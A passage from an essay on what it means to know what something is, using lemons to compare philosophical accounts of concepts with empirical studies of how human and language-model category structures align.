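# Knowing what something is, in people and in machines: philosophical criteria for conceptual understanding

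## What does it mean to know what something is?

To know what something is, in the everyday sense, is to be able to name it, pick it out, explain its nature or at least think about it. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask what it takes to know what a lemon is. Philosophers who study concepts ask what it takes to think about lemons at all. Psychologists study the same capacities by experiment, for instance by timing people as they sort objects into categories. All three groups now have a new case to consider, because neural networks can fluently explain how to zest a lemon without ever having physically encountered one. Whether such a network knows what a lemon is depends partly on facts about the network and partly on what "knowing what something is" means, which is not fully settled.

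The lemon is a useful test case because knowledge of it comes in different forms. A ripe lemon is yellow and oval, with pointed ends and a dimpled, oily rind. You can't tell by looking at one that it grows on a small evergreen tree, that it is a hybrid of the citron and the bitter orange, or that its juice is about 5% citric acid. If you cut and squeeze it, the juice is sour enough to make you wince. If you stir the juice into warm milk, the milk curdles, because acid cancels the electric charge that keeps the milk proteins apart and they clump. People squeeze lemons over fish, put slices in tea and descale kettles with the juice, and most of them don't know that the fruit is a hybrid.

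### Senses of the phrase

Knowing what something is can mean several different things. When a child in a shop asks "What is that?", "a lemon" is a complete answer, and giving it takes little more than knowing the name. Recognising a thing is different and does not require the name. A traveller who bought yuzu (a knobbly East Asian citrus fruit) in Kyoto last year may spot one at once without remembering what it is called. Knowing a thing's nature means knowing what makes it the kind of thing it is, which for lemons involves ancestry and chemistry. Cooks recognised lemons for centuries before anyone understood this correctly. Having the concept may require the least knowledge. Someone who has only overheard that yuzu is a fruit can wonder whether it is sweet, and so can think about yuzu while knowing almost nothing about it.

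Familiarity is the sense in which one knows Paris or a friend's face. Bertrand Russell distinguished it from knowledge of truths in 1912, pointing to the French verbs *connaître* and *savoir*, and epistemologists have since mostly studied knowledge of truths. Some hold that knowing New York is simply knowing facts about it. Moss (2025), in *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, reverses this view by treating knowledge of a fact as familiarity with that fact. On her account, a thing is unfamiliar at first. Then one gets a "window" onto it, pays attention, and crosses a threshold, after which one has some facility with it, such as recognising it next time. Familiarity then grows by degrees, up to expertise and understanding.

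Moss allows for windows other than the senses. Sight is the best one for a colour, she says, but for dinosaurs it may be books or bones, and a good biography can acquaint a reader with someone long dead. If she is right, a person who had only read about lemons could be familiar with them to some degree. How familiar is a separate question, because the best windows for a lemon are presumably taste and smell, though this is a guess and not part of her argument.

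### Why the standard moves with the asker

Suppose someone sees a goldfinch in the garden. Whether they know what bird it is depends on what else it might have been, as Schaffer (2007) points out in *Knowing the Answer*. Almost anyone with decent eyesight knows if the choice is between a goldfinch and a raven, but perhaps only an expert birder knows if the choice is between a goldfinch and a canary, even though the true answer is the same in both cases.

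Schaffer's explanation is that every "what" question is a multiple-choice question whose options come from the context. The question is harder when the wrong options are more plausible. He therefore concludes that a person knows an answer only as the answer to a particular question.

Suppose George W. Bush is on television. Brogaard (2009), in *What Mary Did Yesterday*, argues against the view that a viewer can know whether the person on screen is Bush or a pop star without knowing whether he is Bush or a skilled impersonator. She argues that mentioning the impersonator raises the standard for knowing anything about who is on the screen. Under that higher standard, the viewer no longer knows that it is Bush, and so can't answer the pop star question either. If the standard is held fixed, the two questions are equally hard. Brogaard also reports an older view, due to Steven Boër and William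 Lycan, that what counts as knowing who someone is depends on the interests and purposes of the person making the claim. For example, Lois Lane knows who Clark Kent is for the purposes of office life, but not when the question concerns Superman.

Which account is right matters little here, because on either one the same person can be correctly credited with knowing what something is in one conversation and not in another. A parent who sends a child out for lemons wants to know whether the child can tell them from limes and oranges. A citrus breeder who asks whether a new assistant knows what a lemon is may want to know whether the assistant can tell lemons from citrons.

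The standard can also shift in a second way, which bears more directly on machines. In *Knowing who*, Aloni and Jacinto describe John, who has the ace of hearts and the ace of spades face down in front of him and wins ten euros if he picks spades. Does John know which card is the winning card? He does if the asker wonders whether he understands the game, but not if the asker wonders whether he is going to win, because he can't tell whether spades is on the left or the right. The answer changes because the card is identified by suit in one case and by position in the other, not because "know" is used more strictly. A system that has only text to go on may be in a similar position with a fruit bowl, able to identify the lemon as the sour yellow citrus fruit but not as the thing on the left, behind the apples.

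### A third kind of knowledge?

Since Gilbert Ryle's 1949 work, epistemologists have mostly worked with two kinds of knowledge: knowledge-that, which is knowledge of facts, such as that lemons contain citric acid, and knowledge-how, which is skill, such as being able to peel a lemon in a single strip. Peter Gärdenfors and Andreas Stephens propose adding knowledge-what, which is knowledge of how categories and properties are related. Stephens's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Epistemology* (2024), which reprints their joint article, gives everyday examples, such as being able to tell a blue whale from a dolphin and knowing what chopsticks are for.

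Gärdenfors and Stephens exclude much of what people know about things from knowledge-what. A spider's web is defined partly by being made of protein fibre from the spider's body, and webs characteristically catch insects. They count both facts as knowledge-what. But it is an accident that there are many webs in someone's cellar, so they count that fact as knowledge-that. By the same test, knowing that lemons are sour is knowledge-what, but knowing that the corner shop has run out of them is not.

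Part of their case comes from language. "Spiders have eight legs" stays true when one spider loses a leg, but "all spiders have eight legs" becomes false. The first sentence therefore can't be a loose way of stating the second. It describes what spiders are like as a kind, which allows for exceptions.

Gärdenfors and Stephens base the rest of their case on memory research. The psychologist Endel Tulving divided long-term memory into procedural memory for skills, semantic memory for general knowledge, and episodic memory for events a person has lived through. Gärdenfors and Stephens pair procedural memory with knowledge-how, semantic memory with knowledge-what, and episodic memory with knowledge-that. They argue that knowledge-what cannot be a form of knowledge-that, because different memory systems underlie them.

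The pairing of facts with episodic memory seems to be the weak point. Gärdenfors and Stephens note that Tulving wavered about where facts belong. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review of single-neuron recordings in patients, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) place both facts and concepts in semantic memory. Their example is that Paris is the capital of France, which a person can know without remembering learning it. They also gather evidence that the semantic and episodic systems interact too closely to be strictly divided.

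Amnesia shows the difficulty more clearly. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes Jon, whose hippocampus, a part of the brain that episodic memory depends on, was severely damaged around birth. One day the lift at the underground station near the researchers' laboratory was out of order, and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift, explaining that he always does. Yet Jon keeps up with the news. In a group of 18 patients with the same condition, the mean memory score was 61 and the mean IQ was 95 (100 is average on both scales), but their scores for vocabulary and for matching words with pictures were very high.

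The objection is an inference from both pairs of researchers' findings, since neither pair was writing about Gärdenfors and Stephens. But if people with almost no episodic memory still learn particular facts, it is hard to see how such facts could be stored in episodic memory. These patients were injured very early, however, when the brain can still reorganise itself. Elward and Vargha-Khadem also discuss a patient injured at forty, who kept old knowledge but did poorly with words and celebrities that had appeared since the injury.

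The argument from language still stands, but it has a rival, which Schaffer calls the received view although he rejects it. On this view, knowing what, who, where and when all consist in knowing facts. At six o'clock, knowing what time it is means knowing that it is six o'clock. Similarly, knowing what a lemon is would mean knowing that it is a sour yellow citrus fruit, or something similar. A defender of this view can accept the seven-legged spider without much trouble, by saying that generalizations like "lemons are sour" state facts that tolerate exceptions.

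To some extent the two camps are discussing different things. The received view's usual examples concern particular people, times and places, and Gärdenfors and Stephens explicitly exclude uses like "I know what time it is". They also hold that sorting things into categories comes before language, since pigeons and monkeys do it. Reducing knowledge of what something is to knowledge of facts seems plausible for the person who answers "a lemon" in the shop, but less plausible for recognition, because hardly anyone could state the facts by which they tell the smell of a lemon from the smell of a lime.

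If knowing what a lemon is consists of knowing facts about lemons, a machine could in principle learn everything it needs from text, which contains an enormous number of facts. If sorting and generalising come first, the facts a machine can recite are weaker evidence that it knows what a lemon is, and a tester would do better to look at how it groups things and which properties it extends to new cases.

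### Concepts and conceptions

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts. Someone who believes that lemons float and someone who wonders whether to buy lemons are using the same concept. In what follows, a *concept* is the mental or computational unit a thinker uses to think of a kind, an object or a property, and is written in capitals, as in LEMON. A *conception* is the information a thinker associates with a concept. A cook, a botanist and a toddler all think about lemons, even though they have very different conceptions of them. Rey (2010), in *Concepts versus conceptions (again)*, insists on distinguishing concepts from conceptions because conceptions vary so widely from person to person.

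The case for distinguishing concepts from conceptions rests on disagreement. Lalumera (2013), in *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction*, discusses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man learns the word "sofa" in the normal way but later comes to suspect that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. He proposes sensible tests of this theory and would give it up if the results contradicted it. If his strange beliefs gave him a different concept, he and his neighbours would be talking about different things. But he is wrong about sofas, the same objects his neighbours sit on, so he shares their concept while having a bizarre conception of sofas.

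Mistakes about lemons do not by themselves show that a person or a machine lacks the concept LEMON. Whether a thinker has a concept depends on its *possession conditions*, which are what the thinker must be able to do, or be like, to have it.

*Reference* is the relation between a word or concept and the thing in the world that it is about. Philosophers disagree over how far it depends on the thinker's surroundings. A *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they are not representations, because the tree doesn't use that information and the rings can't be mistaken about it. A shopper who picks up a lemon-shaped bar of soap to squeeze over fish is wrongly representing the soap as a lemon.

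### What the machines learn from

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "she squeezed a slice of lemon" and the network gave "lemon" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave "lemon" one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. No step in this procedure is specific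 to lemons. The network learns what it does about them because that helps it predict text such as recipes, botany articles, chemistry lessons and restaurant reviews, nearly all of it written by people who had tasted a lemon.

Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. They give it sample conversations to imitate. People or other models also rate its answers, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, software can check the answers instead. This training changes the model's behaviour a great deal, but it doesn't give the model any contact with actual lemons.

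Multimodal models train on images or other signals as well as text. In one common method, one network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and caption belong together and less similar when they don't. Another method connects an image network to a language model, so that patches of a picture enter the model alongside the tokens and help it predict the words that follow. Some models also train on sound and video, and some that control robots train on camera images paired with motor commands. A typical multimodal model has therefore processed pictures of lemons on trees, in bowls, sliced and painted in oils, along with accompanying text. It has only descriptions of their sourness, their smell and the give of the rind, whereas most people taste lemons years before they learn any botany.

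### The candidates

Philosophers have proposed, in one form or another, five things that knowing what a lemon is might require:

- **Knowledge of properties:** having the right information about lemons, such as that they are sour and grow on trees.
- **Inference:** drawing the right conclusions, for example from "that's lemon juice" to "keep it away from the milk".
- **Connection to the thing:** having an idea that really is about lemons, because of some link to actual lemons or to people who deal with them.
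- **Perception and action:** being able to tell a lemon by looking or smelling, and to do something with it.
- **Consciousness:** having experiences, such as the taste of something sour.

People who ask whether a machine could have "the same kind of thing" as a person may also be making different comparisons. They may mean the same ability, so that the machine and the person do equally well on every task involving lemons, however they do it. They may mean the same inner organisation, so that in both, for example, the states that stand for lemons and limes lie close together and information about acid feeds into conclusions about milk. Or they may mean the same relation to the world, which depends on how the machine and the person each came to be in touch with lemons. A system could give all the same answers as a cook while working quite differently inside, and two systems could be identical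 inside even though lemons had played a part in the history of only one.

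## Which of a thing's properties must one know?

Of the five candidates, knowledge of properties is the one a school test would check. Someone who thinks that lemons are blue and grow underground doesn't seem to know what a lemon is. But nobody knows everything about lemons, and the man with the odd theory about sofas had the concept despite being wrong about important properties of sofas. An account based on properties therefore has to specify which ones matter and how a thinker's knowledge of them must be connected. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed that this knowledge takes the form of definitions, prototypes, stores of remembered examples, or small causal theories of why the properties occur together.

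### Definitions

On the classical theory, having a concept means knowing conditions that all its instances meet and nothing else does. The theory works well for BACHELOR (an unmarried adult man) and SQUARE. Anyone who insisted that some squares have five sides would seem not to know what a square is, as the theory predicts. The theory also makes it easy to combine concepts, since a white square is whatever meets the conditions for both WHITE and SQUARE.

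Lemons are harder to define. Unripe lemons are green, so-called sweet lemons contain hardly any acid, and a lemon grown inside a cube-shaped mould would still be a lemon. A definition based on ancestry would work better, but cooks have always used the concept without knowing a lemon's ancestry. People seem to use most everyday concepts this way, competently but without being able to give a definition that has no easy counterexamples.

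John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), distinguished two kinds of essence that a definition might describe, the nominal and the real. The nominal essence of gold is the idea people attach to the word, such as a yellow, heavy, malleable metal. Its real essence is the inner constitution that gives it those qualities. Locke thought that people don't know the real essences of natural things and so have to sort them by nominal essence. For a lemon, the nominal essence might be "sour yellow oval fruit", while the real essence would presumably involve its genome. On Locke's view, then, knowing what a lemon is means having a workable list of its observable properties, and he accepted that these lists would vary from person to person.

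### Typical fruit and remembered fruit

In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published ratings of how well various items exemplify their categories. People consider an orange a very good example of a fruit and a squash a poor one. They are also quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category. These differences are hard to explain if the concept FRUIT is a definition, since an item either meets the conditions of a definition or does not.

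Prototype theorists explain the ratings by saying that a concept is a summary of the features its members tend to have, with more weight on the important ones. An item belongs if it matches the summary well enough. A green lemon has the wrong colour but still counts as a lemon because its shape, rind and taste match, so no single property is required.

The standard difficulty is that people give graded ratings even when they know the definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 7 as a better odd number than 447, even though they know that oddness doesn't come in degrees. Typicality ratings may therefore reflect how readily an example comes to mind, without showing what the concept consists of. Prototypes also combine badly. A goldfish, for example, is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish.

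Exemplar theorists think a shopper compares the fruit in front of her with particular lemons and limes she remembers, rather than with a summary. Some of their best evidence concerns features that tend to occur together. Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben reported in 1988 that people find small metal spoons more typical than large metal ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. People could judge this way by comparing each spoon with the teaspoons and kitchen spoons they remember, but not by comparing it with a single average spoon.

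Exemplar theory has trouble explaining how someone who knows yuzu only from hearsay, and so has no examples to remember, can still think about it. The theory also needs some way for a memory to count as a memory of a lemon, and that looks like the sorting ability the theory was supposed to explain.

### The raccoon that looked like a skunk

On both prototype and exemplar theories, whether a thing belongs to a category depends on resemblance. Frank Keil tested this idea in studies collected in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). He told children that doctors had shaved a raccoon's fur, dyed it black, bleached a white stripe into it and put a sac of foul-smelling liquid inside the animal. He then showed them a picture of what looked exactly like a skunk and asked which animal it was. Kindergarten children mostly said it was now a skunk. By about the age of ten, most said it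 was still a raccoon.

When the story was about a coffeepot that someone had made into a bird feeder, children of all ages agreed that it had become a bird feeder, so the older children were not simply averse to change. Even the youngest resisted some changes to living things, such as turning a porcupine into a cactus. Children therefore seem to believe that surgery on an animal's surface can't change what kind of animal it is, and to apply this belief more widely as they get older.

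This fits the view that a concept works like a small theory, in which the properties belong together for a reason. Lemons are sour because their juice contains acid, and the tree makes that acid because of its genes. Psychological essentialism, which Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1989, is the more specific claim that people believe natural kinds have a hidden nature that causes their visible properties, whether or not they know what it is. In Locke's terms, Keil's older children sorted by real essence without knowing what that essence was, which Locke thought people couldn't do.

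Essentialism doesn't fit all the ways people name things. Barbara Malt reported in 1994 that people estimate tea to contain a higher proportion of H2O than swamp water, yet they call only the swamp water "water". Source and use seem to matter as well as hidden composition.

The theory account also has a more general problem, since the botanist and the toddler share the concept LEMON without sharing a theory of lemons. An essentialist can reply that they share only the belief that something hidden makes lemons what they are. That belief alone doesn't distinguish LEMON from LIME, because a person believes the same thing about limes. Something else must tie the belief to lemons in particular, either a few ordinary properties or some link to actual lemons.

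It seems, then, that there is no particular property of lemons that everybody must know. A thinker more likely needs to know enough of their properties, suitably organised. This raises the question of whether anyone can measure that organisation.

### Fruit as points in a space

Gärdenfors proposes doing so with what he calls a conceptual space. Its axes are quality dimensions, which are ways things can vary, such as hue, sourness or weight. Dimensions that belong together form a domain; hue, brightness and saturation make up the domain of colour. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) sets out his distinction between properties, which occupy a region in one domain, and full concepts such as APPLE, which combine several domains. Some domains can matter more than others, and a concept also includes correlations between them, so the theory can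 accommodate the spoons.

Gärdenfors's central hypothesis is that natural categories are convex regions. A region is convex if everything between any two of its members is also in it. If two shades are yellow, for example, so is every shade between them. He and Christian Balkenius claim in *Spaces in the Brain* that this holds for colours, tastes and vowels, and that convexity makes categories easier to learn and to communicate about. Categories are also convex if people sort things by their nearest prototype, using straight-line distance. Convexity also explains why some combinations feel more natural than others. If "yellow" and "sour" each mark out a convex region, then "yellow and sour" does too, but "yellow or sour" may not.

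Suppose that a space has only two dimensions, hue and sourness, each running from 0 to 1. The prototype lemon is at (0.2, 0.8) and the prototype orange at (0.5, 0.3). Someone finds an unfamiliar fruit at (0.4, 0.7), which is rather orange in colour but nearly as sour as a lemon. Its distance from each prototype is

distance = √(*w* × (difference in hue)² + (difference in sourness)²),

where *w* is the weight on hue. With equal weights (*w* = 1), the distance to the lemon is √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22, and the distance to the orange is √(0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.41. The fruit is a lemon. If hue counts nine times as much, the distances become √(0.36 + 0.01) and √(0.09 + 0.16), and the fruit is an orange.

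| Weight on squared hue difference | Distance to lemon | Distance to orange | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.41 | lemon |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | tie |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.50 | orange |

The fruit's hue and sourness are the same in every row, so two thinkers could agree about all its measured properties and about both prototypes, and still disagree about what it is just because they care about different things. For example, a cook making a salad dressing has reason to give most weight to sourness, while someone arranging a still life has reason to give most weight to hue.

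Whose weights count depends on the question. If a machine is fetching fruit for a cook, the cook's weights count, and a machine with different weights will make mistakes by her standards. But if the question is whether the fruit really is a lemon, it's not clear that anyone's weights determine the answer. A citrus breeder would want to know its parentage, which isn't on either axis. Calling a machine's classification wrong just because it differs from most people's assumes that human weights set the standard. That assumption is reasonable for shopping, but anyone who claims that the machine doesn't know what lemons are has to defend it.

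The weights aren't fixed within one person either. According to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in 1977 because people's judgements depend on context and are asymmetric. They may judge A to be more like B than B is like A, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions. But Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can match human judgements very well if the weights change with the context. This preserves the geometric model, but a complete account of what someone knows must then include how they choose weights for each occasion.

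### Choosing the odd one out

Most comparisons of people and networks use a task that supplies the context. A person sees three pictures, say of a lemon, a lime and a tennis ball, and picks the one least like the others. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes how researchers began collecting such choices from online workers for 1,854 kinds of object. The third object determines which similarity between the other two matters. A tomato and milk might go together when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

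According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), Du and colleagues (2025) gave the task to machines and analysed 4.7 million judgements about the 1,854 objects, made by people, the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal model Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. For each group, they used a statistical method that gives every object a position on a small number of dimensions, chosen so that the positions predict the judgements. Each group's judgements yielded a stable space of 66 dimensions.

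Many of the models' dimensions made sense to human readers, including broad categories such as "animal-related" and visual features such as fine-grained patterns. The models' spaces also aligned strongly with the human one and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places. The news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models agreed better with human choices. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind the human judgements, and a reader could roughly place a lemon on such dimensions as "food-related", "plant-related", "spherical or voluminous" and "orange".

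This is good evidence that a system trained on text alone, like ChatGPT-3.5, can sort objects by many of the same dimensions people use, though text-trained models match people less well on sensory and motor properties. Both models are now several generations old, so the result shows the least that such training can achieve, and we can infer little from it about how closely the models of 2026 match people.

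Agreement scores also have to be compared with chance and with how often people agree with one another. Random choice would match a person's answer a third of the time. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that researchers gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and calculated that, because people disagree, no system could match individual human choices more than about 67% of the time. Some triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, have no obvious answer. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used similarities between representations inside language models to predict the choices people had made about pictures, and the predictions fell short of that limit. In a smaller comparison, *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o agreed with people on 47% of triplets of materials.

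The weight given to each property matters in machines too. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) tested six pretrained image networks from the ViT, BEiT and data2vec families. Choices based on distances in the networks' last layers matched human choices only 34.5% to 41.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Using human judgements to fit a transformation that stretches, rotates and shifts each network's space raised agreement by 13.7 percentage points on average.

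The result shows that the relevant information was in the networks and could be extracted. One could say that they had merely weighted it differently, like the still-life painter before being told to think like a cook. But the new weights came from people, so it would be a mistake to credit the networks with organising the information in a human way themselves.

### Right categories, wrong typicality

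In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's, with human ratings of how typical each item is of its category. They then examined more than 40 models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method requires access to a model's internal numbers.

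The researchers first used an algorithm to group items whose representations in the models were close together, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was about 0.45 at the input layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. So the models' representations contain something like FRUIT, FURNITURE and BIRD. The researchers then checked whether typical members lie closer to the category word, for instance whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation with human ratings of typicality was below 0.2 for most models.

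They conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. I think the first half is better supported than the second. A model might hold information about typicality somewhere other than in the distance between "lemon" and "fruit" at the input layer, and could then still answer correctly when asked whether an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash. The low correlations show only that typicality isn't represented as simple distance.

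Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two penalties. One is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is, so dividing eight fruits into two groups of four adds one bit. The other is how widely the members of each category spread around their average position. Lower totals are better, and the groups derived from models always scored lower than the human categories.

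This comparison may be unfair to people. The grouping algorithm, k-means, works by making the spread within groups small. If the researchers measured the spread of the human categories in the models' own spaces, as the formula suggests, then the algorithm's groups had a large advantage. People formed their categories to cook, farm and avoid poison, and had no reason to make them compact in a Llama model's representations.

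The scores of older systems are the biggest problem for measuring knowledge this way. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 on the category test, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, decade-old systems that assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, came close to the best scores of modern language models. If human-like categories were enough for knowing what things are, these two systems would know about as much as a modern language model, yet neither can answer a question about lemons.

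### Convex regions inside networks

Researchers can test a prediction of Gärdenfors's hypothesis directly on networks. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) did so in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, using networks that process images, speech, text, body movements and pictures of blood cells. They took two items that a network put in the same class, say two photographs of lemons, and found the network's internal representation of each. They picked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the representations and fed each point through the rest of the network. If the network still classified most of the points as lemons, the region was nearly convex along that line. A second test used paths through neighbouring data points, to allow for curved spaces.

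The researchers found convexity in all five kinds of network, well above what random labels would produce, and it generally increased when they trained the networks further on a specific sorting task. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) quotes Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, as calling it "surprisingly common in deep networks". The usual final step of a classifying network mathematically guarantees that the regions in its last layer are convex, so only the earlier layers provide real evidence. Classes with more convex regions before the extra training were also easier to recognise after it, as Gärdenfors would expect. But the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounts for about a twentieth of the variation in how easily classes were recognised.

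A network can represent each category as a convex region but arrange the regions in an order no person would recognise. For example, Dorszewski and colleagues note that a network might place all lemons in one convex region, next to the region for cars. In their experiments, extra training on classification raised convexity by 26.9 points on average, but raised agreement with human odd-one-out choices by only 0.58 points. Agreement rose by 10 points in one network and fell by 7.4 in another. Convexity is therefore evidence that a network has well-formed categories, but not that it relates them to one another as people do.

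### From similar geometry to similar knowledge

If a future model matched human similarity judgements as well as people match one another's, there would be some reason to think it knew what lemons are in the same way people do. Ramidi and Scharp review many studies in which networks trained separately on text, images or sound arrange things alike. In one, researchers matched images to words using only the similarities within each system, without any labelled pairs, and classified 51.1% of images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Such matches are unlikely to be coincidences, and the obvious explanation is that the systems have picked up on real relations between things.

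The agreement has limits. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tested whether representations support analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models had the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. This is perhaps unsurprising, since one can't see in a photograph that a city is a capital. It suggests that the match between systems holds for some relations and fails for others, and a single overall score doesn't show which.

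The deeper worry is that something can have the right geometry without knowing anything. Ramidi and Scharp describe research on thousands of odorous molecules, which found that people tended to use similar words, such as "citrus" or "woody", for the smells of molecules with similar chemistry. A spreadsheet of chemical measurements therefore shares some of the structure of human smell, but nobody would say it knows what lemons smell like.

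Geometry can also match for things that don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, such as the words for serpents and monsters. They take this as a reason to doubt that shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. It also means that two systems can agree closely because both learned from people who write similar things, whether or not those things are true.

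A stricter test would check whether different ways of asking reveal the same arrangement. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarities recovered from lists of features, choices among three items and ratings of pairs. In people, the three methods gave much the same structure. In language models such as GPT-3 and FLAN-XXL, the structure depended on the task. Similarities from the models' three-way choices could still account for 82% of the variance in those from human feature lists, so that task alone would have suggested an excellent match. Newer models may well be more consistent, but this design is better than a single similarity score because it tests whether all the answers draw on one body of knowledge.

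Even if a model's space is arranged consistently, with lemon juice close to vinegar and far from cream, the model must still be able to conclude that lemon juice should be kept away from milk.

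## Is it enough to draw the right inferences?

On an *inferential role* account, having the concept LEMON consists in drawing the right inferences with it. Someone who has the concept correctly infers "it's a fruit" and "its juice will curdle milk" from "it's a lemon", and infers "it's a lemon" from "it grew on a lemon tree". For example, a cook who has the concept will keep lemon juice away from milk. The account suits language models well, because anyone can test inferences in writing, without a real lemon.

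The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compares a speaker who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things. The parrot may be just as reliable as the speaker. But a thermostat also responds reliably to cold, and iron to damp by rusting, and nobody thinks that iron has the concept DAMP. According to Brandom, the parrot doesn't grasp how "That's red" relates to other claims. It doesn't treat the remark as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet" or implying "That's coloured".

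Brandom takes the underlying idea from Wilfrid Sellars, for whom grasping a concept is the practical ability to tell what follows from applying it and what applying it follows from. So nobody can have just one concept. A child who has LEMON must also have others, such as FRUIT or SOUR, because these inferences link LEMON to other concepts.

These inferences needn't be formally valid. "There's lightning, so there will be thunder soon" is a good inference because of what lightning and thunder are, though no rule of logic guarantees it. Brandom sees no gain in supposing that the speaker silently adds the premise "if there's lightning, there will be thunder" and then applies logic, when all people show is an ability to tell good inferences from bad ones. On his view, a child can know that lemon juice will spoil the milk without having learned to reason with "if".

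### Which inferences count?

If having the concept LEMON required drawing every inference that anyone, even a botanist, draws about lemons, almost nobody would have it. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke tried to identify which inferences are essential to each concept. His possession conditions all take the form "the concept F is the unique concept C such that, to possess C, a thinker must meet condition A(C)". The condition must not presuppose that the thinker already has the concept, because then it wouldn't explain what having the concept involves.

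His simplest example is AND. To have this concept, a thinker must find three inferences compelling: from two separate thoughts *p* and *q* to "*p* and *q*", from "*p* and *q*" to *p*, and from "*p* and *q*" to *q*. She must find them compelling because of their form, without working them out from anything else. Someone who accepted the sentence "The lemon is ripe and the lime is cheap", but saw no reason to conclude that the lime is cheap, wouldn't mean AND by the word "and".

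This works for AND because the three inferences fully define the concept. Such a condition is much harder to write for LEMON. The man who suspected that sofas were religious objects rejected the inference from "it's a sofa" to "it's for sitting on", which looks as central as any, yet he still shared his neighbours' concept. An inferentialist can make the weaker claim that a thinker must make enough of the usual inferences, but no particular one. The criterion based on knowledge of properties led to the same kind of answer, and neither version specifies how many are enough.

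### Recombining what one knows

Gareth Evans proposed a further condition, the *Generality Constraint*, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It concerns the range of thoughts in which a person can use a concept. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the lemon is sour and the tea is cold can also think that the lemon is cold and the tea is sour. If she could think of sourness only in connection with lemons, she would seem to have a single response to sour lemons and no separate concept SOUR.

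Elisabeth Camp pointed out in 2009 that a thinker can meet this condition in a weaker or a stronger way. The weaker way requires that the thinker would form each combination if they encountered it in the world. A monkey might represent the tea as sour, but only when it had some in its mouth, and it might then do nothing sensible with the thought. The stronger way requires forming new combinations more or less independently of what is happening at the moment. A person with an empty cup in front of her can wonder whether the tea would be too sour with two slices of lemon, and then put in only one.

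Quilty-Dunn denies that concepts must be independent of the stimulus. In his view, which he traces to Jerry Fodor, a concept is just a certain sort of representation, and having one requires no particular mental ability. He argues from experiments that people's perceptual representations of objects have conceptual structure, and that these representations develop before creatures can use them in inference. If he is right, drawing good inferences is evidence that a thinker has a concept, but a thinker could have the concept without drawing them.

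Language models appear to recombine concepts freely. They can describe sour tea, cold lemons or a lemon the size of a bus. But their training text is so large that it is hard to know which combinations are new to them. Researchers therefore train networks on small artificial datasets that leave out certain combinations, then test the networks on those combinations.

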